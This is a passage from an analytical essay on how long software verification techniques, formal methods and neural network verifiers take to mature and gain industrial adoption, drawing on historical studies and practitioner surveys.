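A bug-finding project can then serve as a trial for a more ambitious use. By the end, the team knows whether the verifier can read its networks, how often it returns "unknown" and how much engineering time it takes. The team can use these findings for much of its estimate of p and c before deciding whether to pay for qualification.

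### How long software techniques took to mature

If the model is right, expensive techniques should spread slowly, with most organisations waiting for someone else to go first. In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published a study of how 17 software technologies of the 1960s and 1970s had spread. The technologies included Unix, structured programming, compiler construction and formal verification.

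They divided each history into six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, trials by the developers' own group, trials by outsiders, and popularisation. Within the last phase, they marked the dates when 40 and 70 per cent of the community had adopted the technology. Pfleeger reports that a technology took 17 years on average to get from concept formulation to the point where popularisation could begin, with a range of 11 to 23 years. Once developed, a technology took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

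Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, lists how far 14 of the technologies had matured in 1985. Only six had reached popularisation, and formal verification was still in the fifth phase, with outsiders trying it. If the 17-year average includes only technologies that had finished maturing, it is too low, because it leaves out the slower ones. Pfleeger also criticises the study for defining "technology" so loosely that it covered both a single Air Force regulation and the whole field of software engineering.

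The estimated date when neural network verification will mature depends on the starting year. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early verifier for small networks in 2010, and counting 17 years from then gives 2027. Counting from Reluplex in 2017 gives 2034, with a range from 2028 to 2040. These dates are only a rough guide. According to Locklear, Redwine and Riddle themselves said that it would be difficult if not impossible to predict one technology's progress from the histories of others.

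Their list of what slows a technology down is more useful and fits the model well. It includes high cost, the time needed to spread a technology within an organisation, and contracts that give suppliers no reason to try anything new. They also found that easily modified technologies spread more slowly, because users alter them first. This could be a problem for verifiers written with AI tools, since each company could easily make its own version and would then have to test and maintain it alone.

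AI coding tools may greatly shorten the development phase, but they do less to shorten the trials. Locklear reports that trials within the developers' own group took at least three years. A project two years from its preliminary design review could not have waited that long. Redwine and Riddle recommended introducing a technology in small steps, with trial use and careful records of what it achieved. A team would move from using verification to find bugs to using it to replace tests in the same way.

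### Who goes first

Some organisations adopt a technique long before there is good evidence that it works. Pfleeger uses a classification by the sociologist Everett Rogers, in which 2.5 per cent of potential users are innovators who enjoy taking risks and 13.5 per cent are early adopters. The next 34 per cent will try something that has worked elsewhere, especially if it comes with training guides and a simple interface. Another 34 per cent want most of the uncertainty removed first, and the last 16 per cent adopt it only when they are sure of success or somebody forces them.

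Her examples show the risk of adopting a technique early. Many companies bought computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools that later disappeared from the market, and trained their developers in methods that hardly anyone went on to use. A company that builds its safety case on a university's verifier could have the same trouble if the doctoral student who maintains the verifier leaves.

Customers and regulators can overcome companies' reluctance to go first by making a technique compulsory. The British Ministry of Defence did this by requiring formal methods for safety-critical systems. Pfleeger objects that there was little evidence of their benefits at the time, and no agreement on what counted as a formal method. Such a rule stops companies from waiting for each other, but if the technique turns out to be poor, they will all have wasted money on it.

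### What practitioners report

In 2009, Jim Woodcock and colleagues published a survey of 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Respondents said that quality had improved in 92 per cent of them. About five times as many projects reported lower costs as higher ones, though more than half saw no effect on cost or had no data. These results support the claim that B can exceed c, but they are probably too favourable, because the sample consisted of projects that had adopted formal methods, and companies that tried them and gave up are much harder to find.

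Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America for a study published in 2020. The respondents generally considered formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but did not find them easy to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main obstacles. Hubert Garavel and colleagues published a survey of 130 experts in the field the same year. The experts most often said that industrial use is limited because engineers lack training, and almost as often that academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance. Training and maintenance are part of M, and neither gets much cheaper when an AI model writes the code. Most of these experts develop formal methods, so they may underrate the possibility that projects have little use for them.

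The evidence on machine learning is thinner. Alex Serban and colleagues surveyed 313 practitioners in 2020 about 29 recommended engineering practices, such as checking training data and automating tests. Larger teams tended to adopt more of them. This fits the model, since a larger team can spread the one-off cost over more work, but larger teams may also have more experienced staff or stricter customers.

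Also in 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning systems, including adversarial inputs. Twenty-five said they did not have the right tools to secure their systems. Free libraries for adversarial search already existed, and the algorithms had been public for years. The organisations lacked tools that fit into their ordinary work, and the money spent on maturing a technique goes towards building them.
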